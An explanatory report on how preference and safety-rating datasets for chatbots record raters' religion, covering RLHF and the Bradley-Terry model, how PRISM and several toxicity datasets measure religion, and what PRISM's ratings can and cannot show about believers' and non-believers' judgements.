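# Preference datasets that record raters' religion, and what they show about religious disagreement

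## Preference data, safety ratings and the people who supply them

A preference dataset records how people chose between or scored the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use these datasets to train and test chatbots. The people who judge the answers are called raters (many papers say "annotators" or "labelers"), and they are usually paid. Researchers have begun to ask who the raters are, and a few have asked about their religion. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the survey answers of 1,500 people, including their religion, to their scores of responses from 21 language models. A large toxicity dataset from 2021 contains ratings from people who also stated how important religion was to them. There is little direct evidence on religion and the rating of AI systems, and most of it comes from these two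 sources.

The question matters because developers turn raters' judgements into the behaviour of a product that everyone else then uses.

### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample requests, and trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same request from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's opinion can have a large influence on the data.

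The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that takes a request and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the answer. In the last step, the chatbot answered new requests, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the chatbot towards answers with high scores. No person rated anything at this stage. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

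The effect was large enough that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their models to the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and indirectly to those of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions.

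According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. He associates the preference stage largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI models. In *Lecture 7*, a course lecture on synthetic data, Lambert traces this change to GPT-4-class models, the first reliable enough to provide feedback. He says it is unknown how developers balance human and AI feedback in the newest systems. It is therefore uncertain how far evidence about human raters applies to current chatbots.

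AI feedback may still reflect the preferences of human raters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three AI models judge pairs of answers that both crowd workers and screened experts had already compared. All three models agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests, without having tested it, that this may be because the models were trained on preference data from crowd workers.

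### Preferences and safety ratings

A preference is a judgement about which answer is better, while a safety rating is a judgement of how harmful, toxic or offensive a text, image or response is. A rater may prefer answer A to answer B and still find both offensive. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between feedback that compares outputs in pairs and feedback that scores how far an output breaks a set of rules.

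Ouyang and colleagues collected both preference data and safety ratings. Besides ranking answers, their contractors marked whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. Early in the project, the contractors also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful" in general, but the team dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. A rater's convictions can influence that kind of speculation.

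Developers sometimes pool judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that in one Anthropic dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input showing which standard each rater applied.

Datasets also differ in whether raters pick a winner, grade how much better the winner is ("much better", "slightly better") or score each answer separately. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings, and several projects have collected graded choices but then reduced them to a plain win or loss. PRISM's participants rated answers on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that they didn't see. Researchers can turn such scores into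 a ranking, but they can't recover the scores from a ranking because it doesn't record how strongly a person felt.

### The Bradley-Terry model and a question about prayer

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

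The probability P that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and P moves towards 1 as A's lead grows. A's score minus B's equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as the formula allows. In practice, the algorithm minimises the average of −ln Q over all comparisons, where Q is the probability of the choice the rater made.

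Suppose that ten raters compare two answers to a question about prayer. Answer A presents prayer as a calming habit, and answer B presents it as a conversation with God. All seven non-religious raters choose A, and all three religious raters choose B. If P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A, the average loss over the pooled votes is −0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P). This is lowest at P = 0.7, so the learned gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of A.

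Nobody could tell from the 0.7 or the 0.85 that the split was religious. The figures would be the same if the raters had split by age, or if all ten had been like-minded but unsure and each picked A seven times in ten. The pooled gap of 0.85 also describes none of the ten raters. If the developer fitted the two groups separately, with no penalty on large scores, the best-fitting gap would grow without limit, in favour of A for the non-religious raters and in favour of B for the religious ones.

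The last stage of training can then enlarge the majority's lead. In the basic objective that Ouyang and colleagues give, a weight β sets how strongly the chatbot is penalised for departing from its starting behaviour. If the chatbot began by giving A and B equally often, the ideal solution gives A rather than B at odds of exp(0.85/β) to 1. With β at 1, those odds are 7 to 3, the same as the votes. With β at 0.1, they exceed 4,700 to 1, and a religious user would practically never see answer B. Both values of β are illustrations, but lowering β always increases the share of responses that give the majority's answer.

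Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a rater's judgement but does not reach the reward model. A rater's identity is hidden context whenever developers combine the data anonymously. In their example, an assistant serves college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about a grant for poor students. Training on the applicants' feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the wealthy majority but seriously harms the poor applicants.

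They also prove that when there are many possible answers, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Borda count doesn't reflect how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose the non-religious raters in the prayer example would score A at 60 and B at 55 out of 100, while the religious raters would score A at 10 and B at 90. A still wins the vote seven to three, but its average score is 45 and B's is 65.5. A model fitted to the scores by least squares would recover those averages and rank B first. Kirk and colleagues chose scores for PRISM partly to capture this intensity, and conceded that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

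The calculation so far assumes a reward model that fits its data perfectly. Such a model would keep some information about disagreement, since a vote of nine to one produces a gap of about 2.2 and a vote of seven to three a gap of only 0.85. Real reward models may lose even that information. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted similar gaps whether raters agreed or disagreed about a pair of answers, even when the training data included every rater's label.

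### Pooled labels and individual labels

Many datasets discard disagreement between raters before training. Under majority voting, each item gets the label most raters chose, so the prayer comparison would be recorded only as "A". *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the method as easy to apply and hard to outperform, but repeats an earlier warning that it can override valid minority views.

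*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) tried to measure how many raters' views are poorly reflected in majority labels. The study compared each rater's labels with the majority label on the items they rated. In a task on recognising disgust in text, 27 of 82 raters agreed only weakly with the majority (a kappa below 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a sentiment task, so did about a third of raters, more than 450 people. The study also grouped raters by gender, race and political affiliation to see which groups' views the majority label matched best.

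Summary results can hide both disagreements between groups and errors in predicting them. Jha examined 2,885 comparisons on which the crowd workers agreed among themselves and the experts did too. The two pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, yet the six models tested ranked in the same order whichever pool supplied the labels. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an extreme hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option. A model that predicts these two figures the wrong way round still predicts the correct figure for the whole population, 50%.

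To find the split in the prayer example, an analyst would need rater identifiers, a field for religion, and several raters on the same item. Identifiers show which ratings came from the same person. Without them, an analyst could mistake 300 votes from one religious rater for the votes of 300 believers. According to Jha, the publishers of HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, released averaged scores without rater identities. Few datasets have a field for religion.

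Measuring disagreement requires different people to rate the same items, and this is the requirement people most easily forget. To save money, most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were each judged by only one contractor. PRISM links every score to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile, but participants rated answers in their own conversations, so no two people scored the same item. If religious participants gave lower scores on average, they might be harsher judges, or they might have asked questions that chatbots answer badly. An analyst has to separate those explanations statistically.

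Even with overlap, one item proves little. If religion had no bearing on the votes about prayer, the chance that exactly the three religious raters would cast the three votes for B is 1 in 120. That is suggestive for one question, but a dataset of several thousand questions would contain a fair number of such splits by luck. Chance splits are more likely with four raters to an item, as in the dataset that Jha used. When two raters are religious, two are not and the vote is tied, the vote splits exactly along religious lines one time in three by chance. A real religious difference has to show up as a pattern over many items and many people. The analyst must still ask whether religion or something correlated with it, such as country, explains the pattern.

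### Why religion might matter to ratings

Raters' religious beliefs could affect their ratings on some subjects. A devout rater may mark as offensive a joke about a prophet that a non-believer finds mildly funny. Belief could also divide raters over frank writing about sex, or over answers that defend abortion or flatly deny that God exists. Ouyang and colleagues accepted that their contractors' beliefs and cultural backgrounds might affect the value judgements in the task. Kirk and colleagues used "is abortion wrong?" as their example of a subjective question, and named religion among the topics that participants might raise when talking to a chatbot about their values.

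The claim that believers and non-believers rate differently is only a hypothesis at this point, and there are reasons to expect it to fail on most items, since much of what raters judge is clarity, tone and accuracy. PRISM's participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100, but their views on the importance of value alignment varied widely around an average of 54. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings from four fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of the contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for those included. The difference is small, but all of these contractors had passed the same screening test and so may have been unusually alike.

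If the hypothesis is right, religious and non-religious raters should differ most on questions about God, sex, abortion and blasphemy, and hardly at all on recipes and computer code. The differences should also appear between believers and non-believers who live in the same country.

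## Which datasets record religion, and how they ask about it

The few datasets that record raters' religion measure it in different ways. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to name their religion. For their large 2021 toxicity dataset, Kumar and colleagues recorded how important religion was to each rater. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) describe the data this way in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*.

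Two dataset papers from 2026 each report the religion of a small team of raters. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) reports it for the people who judged Reddit comments in six languages. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 12 raters in India, who judged AI models' answers to questions about images.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Religion question | Answers | Is the religion field public? |
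|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (collected 2023, published 2024) | Chatbot responses, on a slider from 1 to 100 | 1,500 surveyed, of whom 1,396 held conversations | "What is your religious affiliation?" | Typed answer or "Prefer not to say"; later sorted into 12 categories, then 6 | Yes, including the typed answers |
| Toxicity dataset of Kumar and colleagues (2021) | Toxicity of texts | 4,408 in one filtered version | How important religion is to the rater | Degree of importance | Outside researchers have used it |
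| ToxiREX (2026) | Whether Reddit comments are toxic, and what they imply | 17 | Raters gave their religion on request | Islam, atheist, agnostic, agnostic atheist, none | Yes, for each rater |
| Pluralis v0.1 (2026) | Safety and cultural appropriateness of answers about images | 12 in India, others elsewhere | Taken from the vendor's rosters in India | Hindu, Muslim, Catholic | As totals for each language team |

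Zhang and Çöltekin also used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (Kennedy et al., 2020). They list its raters' education, political ideology, age, gender, race, sexuality and whether they were parents, but not their religion. The list covers the variables used in their own models, so the corpus itself may still record religion.

PRISM is unusual among collections of feedback on language models because it records participants' religion. Kirk and colleagues compared its participants with those of five earlier feedback studies, including the one behind InstructGPT. The comparison covers gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity and education, but not religion.

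### How PRISM's typed answers became categories

PRISM's participants filled in a survey before they talked to any chatbot. They answered the religion question in a free-text box because Kirk and colleagues thought no preset groups could cover all the ways people identify themselves across cultures and regions. Answers averaged 12 characters, though one was 112.

The participants gave 137 distinct answers, though not necessarily 137 religions, since "Catholic" and "Roman Catholic" would count as two answers. Kirk and colleagues first had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, sort the answers into categories, but found that it made errors and crude generalisations about religion and ethnicity. For example, when a participant gave "american" as an ethnicity, the model returned "white".

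Two authors therefore checked the labels by hand, first independently and then together. They agreed on 96% of the religion answers and had five left to resolve. They had only the typed answers to work from for religion, but for ethnicity they could often consult a second answer that participants had given to Prolific, the recruitment platform.

The 96% refers to distinct answers, not people, so a single error could misplace one participant or dozens, depending on how many people typed that answer. Both authors were also checking the same machine-made labels, which may have made their judgements more alike.

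The result was 12 categories, which Kirk and colleagues then merged into six groups for broader analysis:

| Category | Participants | Share | Merged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 762 | 50.8% | No affiliation (851) |
| Agnostic | 71 | 4.7% | No affiliation (851) |
| Spiritual | 18 | 1.2% | No affiliation (851) |
| Christian | 487 | 32.5% | Christian (487) |
| Jewish | 42 | 2.8% | Jewish (42) |
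| Muslim | 31 | 2.1% | Muslim (31) |
| Buddhist | 12 | 0.8% | Other (30) |
| Folk religion | 6 | 0.4% | Other (30) |
| Hindu | 5 | 0.3% | Other (30) |
| Other | 4 | 0.3% | Other (30) |
| Sikh | 3 | 0.2% | Other (30) |
| Prefer not to say | 59 | 3.9% | Prefer not to say (59) |

Each step loses information. The 12 categories include only one for Christians, so Catholics and Baptists are counted together. They include none for atheists, so convinced atheists are probably grouped with people who never think about religion. The six merged groups then combine Buddhists, Hindus, Sikhs and followers of folk religions, who have little in common except that there are few of each in the sample. Kirk and colleagues used the merged groups to gain statistical power, and acknowledged that a category such as "Other" has limited real-world meaning.

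Researchers can undo these choices because the public survey file contains each participant's typed answer, detailed category and merged group. A researcher interested in Catholics or atheists can regroup participants from their typed answers.

### PRISM's religious composition

Just over half of PRISM's participants were non-religious, and about a third were Christian. The other religions together account for 103 people, or 7%. The sample also leans young and educated, with half of the participants under 35 and nearly three in five holding a university degree. Kirk and colleagues recruited in English through a single platform, and they warn that its workers are active internet users who chose a paid task. The large non-religious share may partly reflect who uses such platforms.

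Fifty-nine participants chose "Prefer not to say" for religion, compared with 23 for marital status and one for age. Nobody knows how many of these 59 people were believers.

The group sizes limit what PRISM can show. If a share p of a group holds some preference, the 95% margin of error on that share is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people in the group. For a preference that half the group holds, the margin is about 3 percentage points for the 851 people with no affiliation, 4 points for the 487 Christians, 15 points for the 42 Jews and 18 points for the 31 Muslims. An estimate for the five Hindus would be close to worthless. A gap between Muslims and people with no affiliation would have to reach about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance.

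Even these margins are too narrow. They are calculated as if the participants were a random sample of everyone who shares their religion, but crowdworkers are not a random sample. They are also based on all 1,500 people surveyed, including 104 who never held a conversation.

None of the countries where PRISM's participants said they lived has a Muslim or Hindu majority, so nearly all, and perhaps all, of its 31 Muslims and five Hindus belonged to a religious minority in their country. Their ratings may tell us little about how Muslims in Indonesia or Hindus in India would judge the same answers.

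PRISM's percentages are a poor guide to the religious make-up of the United States or Britain. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples from both countries to resemble the national population, but matched them only on age, ethnicity and gender, so the shares of Christians, Muslims and non-religious people may not be close to the national ones. Researchers could check this, since the survey file gives each participant's country and religion, but the check would be imprecise. The rebalanced American sample contains 230 people, so if half of them were non-religious, the margin of error would be about 6 points. People may also answer PRISM's blank box differently from a national survey's list of religions.

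### Belonging, believing, practice and importance

A survey can ask about at least four aspects of being religious. Belonging means identifying with a religion or its community. Believing means accepting its claims, for instance that God exists. Practice is what a person does, such as praying, fasting or attending services. Importance is how much a person says religion matters to them.

The four often go together, but they don't have to. A woman from a Jewish family may call herself Jewish and light candles every Friday evening but be sure there is no God. A man who has left his church may still pray each night, yet answer "none" on a survey question about his religion. Someone else may believe in God without giving it much thought.

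PRISM's question is about belonging to a religion. When Kirk and colleagues sorted the answers, they were unsure where to place a person who identifies with a religion culturally but is an atheist. They generally assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, whatever the person believed, so a participant who typed "cultural Jew, atheist" would count as Jewish.

Conversely, the group with no affiliation includes the 18 people in the "spiritual" category, some of whom may believe in a god or a higher power, and 71 agnostics, who may be undecided. The group's name accurately describes their lack of affiliation, but its size is not a count of non-believers.

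This mixing can hide a real difference. Suppose that believers give an answer an average score of B and non-believers give it N. Suppose also that a share m of the people with a religion do not believe, and that a share k of those without one do. The two groups' average scores are then:

Religion named: (1 − m)B + mN

No religion named: kB + (1 − k)N

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − m − k)(B − N). If three in ten people with a religion did not believe and one in ten people without a religion did, a 10-point gap between believers and non-believers would appear in the data as a 6-point gap. These shares are hypothetical; PRISM's survey did not ask about belief, so the real ones are unknown. A small gap between PRISM's Christians and its participants with no affiliation could therefore reflect a larger gap between believers and non-believers.

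The calculation assumes that a non-believing Christian rates answers as any other non-believer would, which may be wrong. Belief seems the most likely influence on whether a rater prefers an answer that describes prayer as a calming habit or one that describes it as a conversation with God. Belonging might matter more when a joke insults the rater's community, since an atheist from a Muslim family could still be offended by one that insults Muslims. Kirk and colleagues cite studies that connect both belonging and believing to trust and altruism, but they leave open which matters more for people's opinions of AI systems.

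Every PRISM participant also wrote a short description of their values, core beliefs or guiding principles. Someone who wrote about raising children in the faith probably considers religion important, and researchers could code the descriptions for such statements. They couldn't infer much from a description that doesn't mention religion, because the instructions didn't mention it either and a devout person might have written about honesty or family instead.

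### Importance without affiliation

For the toxicity dataset of Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, Zhang and Çöltekin list the importance of religion to raters but not their religious affiliation. The other seven characteristics they list are education, political ideology, age, gender, race, sexuality and income. An analyst with only these eight variables could not distinguish a devout Catholic from a devout Muslim who gave the same answer to the importance question.

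Asking raters how important religion is to them has some advantages. It places every rater on one scale, so analysts avoid very small groups, such as five Hindus, and can check whether ratings rise or fall steadily as religion becomes more important. It also separates people for whom religion is a large part of life from those who only identify with their family's religion. If religious commitment is what affects ratings, importance may be the better measure.

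Asking only how important religion is to a rater can conceal differences between religions. Suppose devout Christians rate a joke about Jesus 2 points more toxic than non-devout raters do, while devout members of other faiths rate it the same as non-devout raters. If half of the devout raters are Christian, the data will show a 1-point gap between devout and non-devout raters, which describes neither half. The low end of the scale can also group together people with different views. A campaigning atheist and a person with no interest in religion may both call religion unimportant, but they could react very differently to an answer that treats the existence of God as a fact.

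Findings from the two main datasets are hard to compare because PRISM asked raters what their religion was, while Kumar and colleagues asked how much religion mattered to them. A lapsed Catholic who typed "Catholic" in PRISM's survey would be in the Christian group, but would probably have landed near the bottom of Kumar and colleagues' scale, alongside many of the people PRISM records as non-religious. A religious difference could therefore appear in one dataset and not in the other without the results contradicting each other.

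Unlike PRISM, the toxicity dataset has several ratings of the same text. Zhang and Çöltekin dropped texts with fewer than four raters and raters who had supplied fewer than 20 labels. The remaining texts had about six raters each on average.

### Small teams of raters

ToxiREX consists of Reddit threads about major events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. For each language, three people judged whether a comment might be toxic and, if so, what it implied. Schouten and colleagues asked the raters about themselves to indicate their possible biases. Of the 17 raters, six gave their religion as Islam and ten described themselves as agnostic, atheist or of no religion. One, who worked on English, gave no answer, and nobody named Christianity.

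The six Muslims made up the whole of the Turkish and Arabic teams, while the ten raters who reported no religion worked on Dutch, English, German and Spanish, so no comment has ratings from both groups. Any difference between the groups' ratings could come from the language, the comments themselves or the raters' ages rather than religion, since all six Muslims were between 18 and 24.

The published totals show no obvious religious pattern. By majority vote, the raters marked about 42% of the Arabic comments and 48% of the Turkish ones as possibly toxic. The share in the other four languages ranged from 34% for Dutch to 53% for Spanish, so the two Muslim teams fall in the middle. A shared religious label did not guarantee agreement either. Agreement on toxicity (kappa) was 0.60 in the Turkish team and 0.42 in the Arabic team, whose three members came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan. It was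 0.32 in the Dutch team, where everyone was agnostic or atheist.

Pluralis more closely resembles chatbot safety testing. Each of its 6,448 prompts, which come from six places in Asia, pairs a short text with an image. Neither part is harmful alone, but together they can touch on a local law or taboo. In one example, a user asks whether to give somebody a clock. A clock is an ordinary present in many countries, but it is taboo in Chinese-speaking cultures because the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral. Raters judged whether a model's response was safe and, separately, whether it was culturally appropriate, which includes respecting religious values and taboos.

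A rater's religion could affect the second judgement. Parrish and colleagues found that religious and mythological insensitivity was a more prominent cause of inappropriate content in the Indian prompts than in those from elsewhere, which they connect with India's many religions. But all four raters in the Hindi team and all four in the Tamil team were Hindu, so their ratings cannot show whether a Muslim or a Christian would have judged the same responses differently.

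The third Indian team, which worked in English, had two Muslims, one Hindu and one Catholic. With only one rater from a religion, an analyst can't separate the religion's influence from that person's habits. Two raters are hardly better, since the two Muslims would be the two strictest of the four one time in six by chance.

Outside India, whether raters' religion was recorded depended on who had hired them. The vendor in Singapore did not collect religious affiliation for its 15 raters, and the figures for the Korean teams cover age, gender and location but not religion.

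The Indian figures are still useful for identifying whose judgement the labels contain. Parrish and colleagues used their raters' labels as the reference answers for an automated judge, which is meant to assess models at a scale human raters could not manage. For Hindi, and for Tamil as used in India, the judge's standard of what is religiously appropriate comes only from Hindus.

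## How believers and non-believers rate chatbot answers in PRISM and later preference data

PRISM contains the data needed to compare how believers and non-believers rate chatbot answers, but no such comparison appears to have been published. Kirk and colleagues included religion in their analysis of what people talked about, and they measured how much people disagreed about identical answers. They do not discuss how Christians, Jews, Muslims or people with no affiliation scored answers about God or abortion. Their published results do not rule out a sizeable religious difference.

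### Six conversations and a slider

After the survey, 1,396 participants talked to chatbots on a website built for the study. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have six conversations, two of each of three types. Unguided conversations could be about anything. Values-guided conversations had to be about something important to the participant, and the instructions gave religion as one of several examples. Controversy-guided conversations had to be about something that people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree about. Participants chose the type before typing their opening message.

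The website sent that message to four models picked at random from the 21 and showed the answers without naming the models. It left out any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds, so some people saw fewer than four answers. Participants scored each answer on the 100-point slider. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers to each further message. These answers were more alike and their scores were closer together because they came from the same model, so the opening turn is the best place to look for differences between people. In total, participants had 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 answers.

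After each conversation, participants rated their favourite model on qualities such as factuality, safety and values, and rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. A researcher could use these ratings to check whether believers choose an answer for its values more often than non-believers do.

Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in about 50 words, so that length would not sway the scores and participants would not lose patience. The limit is a drawback for anyone interested in religion, because it leaves little room to set out both a religious and a secular view of why people suffer.

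### Who opened a conversation about religion

Participants chose their own subjects, so believers and non-believers could give different average scores just because they asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues first examined this possibility by using software to group the 8,011 opening messages by meaning, which produced 22 topics and left about 30% of the messages unassigned. "Religion and Spirituality" contains 441 messages, or 5.5% of the total. "Discussions on Abortion" contains 158, each from a different person.

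They then compared each group's share of a topic with its share of the sample:

Over-representation factor = (N(g,t) / N(t)) / b(g)

N(g,t) is the number of messages on topic t from members of group g, N(t) is the total number of messages on that topic, and b(g) is the group's share of the sample. Christians make up 32.5% of PRISM's participants. If they had written 200 of the 441 messages about religion, or 45%, their factor would be about 1.4.

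A factor above 1 does not show that religion is the reason. Christians might also be older than other participants, or come more often from countries where people like to discuss religion. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted a regression for each topic:

y = α + β₁(gender) + β₂(age) + β₃(birth region) + β₄(ethnicity) + β₅(religion) + β₆(conversation type) + ε

y is 1 if a message belongs to the topic and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient compares a group with a baseline group, which for religion is the non-religious. If the coefficient for Christians on the religion topic were 0.04, a Christian would be 4 percentage points more likely to open with religion than a non-religious person of the same gender, age group, birth region and ethnicity who had picked the same type of conversation.

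The 22 regressions gave 638 coefficients for personal characteristics, of which 73 were significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce about six. Personal characteristics are evidently somewhat related to what people bring up, but the type of conversation is much more strongly related, with 37 of its 44 coefficients significant.

It is not possible to tell from the total of 73 how many of the significant coefficients concern religion. An appendix chart shows the coefficients for individual groups, but none of the examples Kirk and colleagues give in the text is a religious effect. They mention, for instance, that women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and that people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. They bring up religion only as one possible explanation for why participants from the Middle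 East, nearly all of them from Israel, so often discussed the Israel–Palestine conflict.

On average, the regressions explained 3% of the variation in whether a message belonged to a topic. This low average is compatible with believers raising religion far more often than non-believers, because even a strong effect leaves most of the variation unexplained when a topic is uncommon. For example, if 40% of participants were religious and opened 8% of their conversations with religion, while the rest did so 4% of the time, being religious would double the rate but explain only 0.7% of the variation.

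There is some evidence that people of different religions ask the same things. Kirk and colleagues searched for clusters of nearly identical opening messages and found 273, with about four messages in each. They measured how mixed each cluster's writers were using entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of writers in each category. A group all of one religion has an entropy of 0, and a group split evenly between two has an entropy of 1. They then divided each cluster's entropy by the entropy expected in a random group of the same size and subtracted 1, so a score of zero means the cluster is as mixed as chance would make it. The average score for religion was 0.04.

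Believers and non-believers thus bring up many of the same topics in PRISM. However, the average covers clusters on every subject, and some of the largest consist of greetings, which people type whatever their faith. The opening message is also a weak sign of what somebody believes. Kirk and colleagues point out that people more often ask a chatbot what it thinks of abortion than state their own position. Two people can type the same question and hope for opposite answers, and only their ratings would show the difference.

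### What small average differences can conceal

Kirk and colleagues describe the differences in scores between demographic groups as "very minor", but they don't discuss religion separately. They plot the opening scores of every group with at least 20 members, including PRISM's Christians, Jews and Muslims.

Similar average scores from believers and non-believers would suggest that neither group is much harder to please overall. But they could hide large disagreements on contested subjects, which make up a small part of the data. If believers scored answers about religion 20 points lower than non-believers did, and scored everything else the same, their overall average would be only 1.1 points lower, because 5.5% of conversations are on that topic. If the 20-point gap also extended to abortion, to gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and to the topic that combines the death penalty with assisted suicide,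 the overall gap would still be only 2.5 points, because the four topics together account for 12.5% of conversations.

Even on a single topic, groups with opposite preferences can have the same average rating. If believers give 80 to an answer that affirms God's existence and 20 to one that denies it, and non-believers do the reverse, both groups average 50. A comparison of groups has to account for the content of each answer.

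Kirk and colleagues calculated the difference between men's and women's average scores for every combination of model and topic, and warned that many combinations contained only a few people. They chose gender because it divides the sample into two large groups. Religion would do almost as well, with 851 people who have no affiliation and 590 who named a religion, but Kirk and colleagues published no such breakdown by religion.

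### "Does God exist?"

The most direct evidence would come from believers and non-believers rating the same answer to the same question. PRISM was not designed to collect such ratings, since participants wrote their own messages, but it occasionally did so by chance.

Fourteen of the opening messages asked "Does God exist?" with only trivial differences in wording. Seven came from religious participants and seven from non-religious ones. The askers were balanced by age and gender and came from every region in the study. Another 14 messages asked what the chatbot thought about abortion. About 30% of those came from Christians and the rest from non-religious participants. Each question received up to four answers, from models that varied between participants.

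Three of the people who asked about God got the same one-word answer, "yes", from flan-t5-xxl, one of the less conversational models in the study. They rated it 71, 17 and 17.

Kirk and colleagues do not give the three people's religions in the paper, though anyone could look them up in the public files. Knowing them would reveal very little about whether religion explains the scores, because if three people were drawn at random from seven believers and seven non-believers, there would be a 27% chance that the person who gave 71 was in one group and the two who gave 17 were in the other.

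The scores may also reflect the answer's style and have nothing to do with God. A devout person could find a bare "yes" rudely curt, and an atheist could give it 71 for being direct. Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in a PRISM answer went with a score about 2.7 points higher, after controlling for features such as line breaks and refusals, so a three-letter answer is at a disadvantage whatever it says.

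Two other participants asked which religion is best. The models gave them nearly identical answers, declining to choose, calling religion a personal matter and advising them to find a faith that offered comfort or community. One participant scored the answer 67 and the other 90. The paper does not give their religions either.

### Personal disagreement and religious disagreement

Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases, three of them about religion, in which at least two people had typed identical messages and received identical answers. Across the 40 cases, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores was 35.4 points. They also found 44 cases in which one person had rated identical answers, usually because two related models had replied to a message in the same words. In those cases, the average gap was 5.8 points and the median was 1.

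The gaps between people are much too large to come from imprecise use of the slider, so people did react differently to the same text. The contrast between 35.4 and 5.8 somewhat exaggerates the difference, though, because the highest and lowest scores tend to lie further apart when more people rate an answer. Of the 40 cases, 14 had between three and eight raters, while nearly all of the cases with a single rater had only two scores. Most of those single raters also saw the two identical answers on the same screen, which would encourage them to give matching scores. The 5.8 points measure how precisely someone can place a slider and don't show whether the same person would give the same score a week later.

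These scores are not evidence of religious disagreement, because people disagree almost as widely about answers with no religious content. Eight participants typed "hello" and were offered help in reply. They scored the replies from 21 to 100, a wider range than the three scores for the claim that God exists. Some people use the whole slider while others stay near the middle, and people may differ on whether a friendly greeting deserves a high score.

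The 35.4-point figure combines all pairs of raters. To show that religion plays a part, an analyst would have to separate the pairs by religion and find that a believer and a non-believer differ more, on average, than two believers or two non-believers do.

Even a real religious difference would be hard to see in such gaps. Suppose that scores within each group vary around the group's average with a standard deviation σ, and that the two averages lie d points apart. The average squared difference between two people's scores is then:

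Same group: 2σ²

Different groups: 2σ² + d²

With σ at 30 and d at 10, the typical difference (the square root of these figures) is 42.4 points for two people from the same group and 43.6 for two people from different groups. A 10-point religious gap would interest developers, but it would add only about one point to the typical disagreement between a believer and a non-believer, so comparing the averages of many believers and many non-believers is a far better way to find it.

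PRISM may contain enough similar exchanges to compare how believers and non-believers rate them. Counting similar questions and answers as well as identical ones, Kirk and colleagues found between 124 and 791 sets, depending on how strictly they defined similarity. At the strictest setting, the highest and lowest scores in a set differed by an average of 36.3 points, about the same as for exact matches. At the loosest, the average difference was 47.4 points, but that setting grouped together messages with different slants, such as one asking whether Britain should rejoin the European Union and another stating that it should never have left. Kirk and colleagues encourage other researchers to study these sets. They also caution that participants chose what to ask rather than being assigned to sets at random, so the believers who open with "Does God exist?" may not be typical believers.

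### Refusals

Chatbots often hold back on religion, so believers and non-believers might react differently to refusals. Kirk and colleagues tested how refusals affected scores for all raters together. They fitted a regression to 30,049 answers from the opening turn, predicting each answer's score from its length, its formatting and certain stock phrases. Answers containing a refusal, such as "I cannot engage with", scored about 9 points lower than comparable answers without one (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 11.0). Answers with a disclaimer like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored about 2.3 points lower.

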